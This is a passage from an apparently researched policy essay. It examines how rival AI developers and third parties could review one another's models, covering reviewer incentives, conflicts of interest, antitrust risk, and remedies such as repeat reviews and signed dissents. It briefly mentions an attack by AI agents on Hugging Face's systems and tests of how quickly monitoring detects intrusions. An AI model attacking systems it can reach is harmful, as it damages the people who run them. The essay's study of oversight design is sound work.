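With these values, a reviewer no longer benefits from keeping quiet once the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. A company whose models had few faults would have less reason to fear retaliation, so the safest developers may be the strictest reviewers.

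The 10-point loss is the weakest assumption. A reviewer takes this loss only if outsiders can find out who reviewed the model and what they reported. If the companies keep their reviews confidential, the public may learn about the fault but not that a rival knew about it.

Later checks also discourage exaggeration. If a reviewer gains 2 points from an invented fault that people believe and loses 10 if someone exposes it, the reviewer gains points on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in six.

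### Third parties with commercial ties

Third-party evaluators should not sell a competing model. Hugging Face, which has held early talks with Anthropic about evaluating its models, may not meet this standard. The chip maker Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face. Nvidia develops its own AI models, has a safety framework and signed the White House Accord, so a Hugging Face evaluation under Nvidia's ownership would closely resemble peer review.

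Hugging Face would also have conflicting interests. Nvidia sells more chips when developers train larger models, which gives it a reason to dislike findings that slow training. But Hugging Face hosts open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, so a harsh report on Claude could help its platform. Its staff have rare experience of noticing an attack by AI agents on their own systems. Anthropic could use that experience by giving them a narrow task, such as testing how quickly its monitoring detects a staged intrusion, and forbidding them to pass information to Nvidia.

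METR takes no payment from AI companies, but The American Conservative claims that it has an indirect tie to Anthropic. According to the magazine, part of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, $1 billion over five years. Both claims appear in an opinion article against Amodei's plan and would need to be checked against the organisations' accounts. If the Accenture figure is right, the company's wider business with Anthropic matters more than any evaluation fee, because a harsh report could put all of that business at risk.

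These ties would tend to make an evaluator lenient, but they don't determine what it writes. METR, for example, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds.

The pool of experts is so small that the same people have ties to several of the organizations involved. According to Asianet Newsable, SAFA's working group considered as scientific advisers both Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. SAFA is supposed to set the qualifications for auditors. If Barnes advised it on them, she would be helping to decide whether METR and its competitors qualified.

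Unlike a rival, which may be too harsh in order to win business, a third party mostly has reasons to be lenient.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers are unlikely to violate it by testing each other's models and reporting faults, but the risk is much greater if they also agree on when to release the models.

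Amodei's September plan called for companies to set common safety standards and limit the pace of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The Indian Express quotes him as writing that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than permission to talk about safety.

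Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies work together. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the request a ruse.

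OpenAI did not think it needed an antitrust waiver just to talk with other developers. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Several current and former officials agree that existing law allows such cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, invited developers with specific concerns to a meeting.

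The closest precedent is a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a description of a new way around a model's safeguards would fit that precedent well, but sharing a launch date, a price or a training schedule would not. According to Mondaq, the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate on release dates or the pace of development.

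Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages that registered joint ventures may have to pay, but the firm thinks it gives such agreements only partial protection.

In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The suit is about pacing, not mutual testing, and public endorsements of an idea may not amount to an agreement. But it shows that friendly remarks from officials don't stop customers from suing.

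The legally safest design for peer review would have reviewers report technical faults and leave release decisions to each developer. Companies could ask the Justice Department for its view of such a plan in advance by requesting a business review. Under this design, however, reviewers would have no power to stop a dangerous release. If the public wants someone to have that power, a regulator can hold it with much less legal risk than a group of competitors.

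### Testing the remedies

Random assignment was one of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, but it would help less among AI developers, because a developer could later review its own reviewer and retaliate, while Gujarat's factories never audited their auditors. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House Accord reviewed one another, and a lottery assigned each one a reviewer every round. If A reported a fault in B's model, B would have a one in five chance of reviewing A in any later round. Over nine more rounds, B would get nearly two chances to retaliate on average, and A would lose about 9 points under the scoring in the earlier example. A gained only 2 by reporting. Even if only B retaliated, the pool would need about 24 companies before A gained more than it lost by reporting.

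It would be easier to add reviewers who have nothing to fear from retaliation. A team might include engineers from two of the developer's rivals, a biologist from a university and an auditor from a nonprofit. The engineers could hide a fault only by keeping it from the other two or persuading them to stay silent, and could exaggerate one only if the other two believed them. INPO's mixed teams are a milder version of this. But the outsiders may not follow the technical argument, in which case the engineers will decide the result anyway.

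If developers paid into a common fund and an independent board hired the assessors, a single company such as Anthropic could not punish an assessor for a report it disliked by ending the assessor's contract. But the fund's largest contributors could still jointly press for cheaper or gentler reviews. SAFA would face this problem if its three founders paid most of its budget and chose its board. As planned, SAFA would also lack the government oversight that FINRA has.

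Having a second team repeat some reviews directly raises the chance that hidden faults are discovered. In the payoff example, reviewers no longer gained by keeping quiet once that chance passed 25%. If the second team finds 80% of the faults that reviewers hide, it would have to repeat about 31% of the reviews, chosen at random after the first team has reported, to reach 25%. Repeating that many would be expensive, but checks could concentrate on the safeguards that matter most. The second team shouldn't come from another developer that expects to be reviewed, because it would have the same reason to keep quiet.

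Limiting what reviewers see protects secrets but can make the review worse. A neutral host could run a rival's tests, give the rival only the answers that failed, and delete the rest, so the rival would learn less about the model and have little material for distillation. Reviewers could also avoid work on competing products for a few months afterwards. But under these restrictions rivals would test only finished products and miss internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Someone else would have to inspect the company's internal systems and records.

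If a reviewer who disagreed with the team could publish a signed opinion, findings would be harder to hide, and outsiders could later check who had been right. This would make the penalty for hiding a fault more credible and expose reviewers who repeatedly raised false alarms. The opinion could immediately state how serious the fault was but leave out the technical details until the developer had fixed it, so that attackers couldn't use them.

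All of these measures depend on a company accepting a bad result. Musk would call in the government only as a last resort, and even then the government must be able and willing to act. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the same point about embedded evaluators. He argues that the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compares them have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The record of Responsible Care, which had almost no penalties, supports his argument.

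The White House has so far preferred deadlines without penalties. Officials met the Accord's signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they would aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Amodei's proposed law would let the authorities block a model they judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough because a single company that abandons them can endanger the public.

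Governments have conflicts of interest as well. The US government reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to withhold their models from UK AISI, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed the ban after a British minister lobbied against it, according to Coates, in *UK best placed to lead on global AI safety rules*. Government review is a weaker backstop if officials can suspend it for diplomatic reasons than if a law requires it, and the United States does not yet have such a law.
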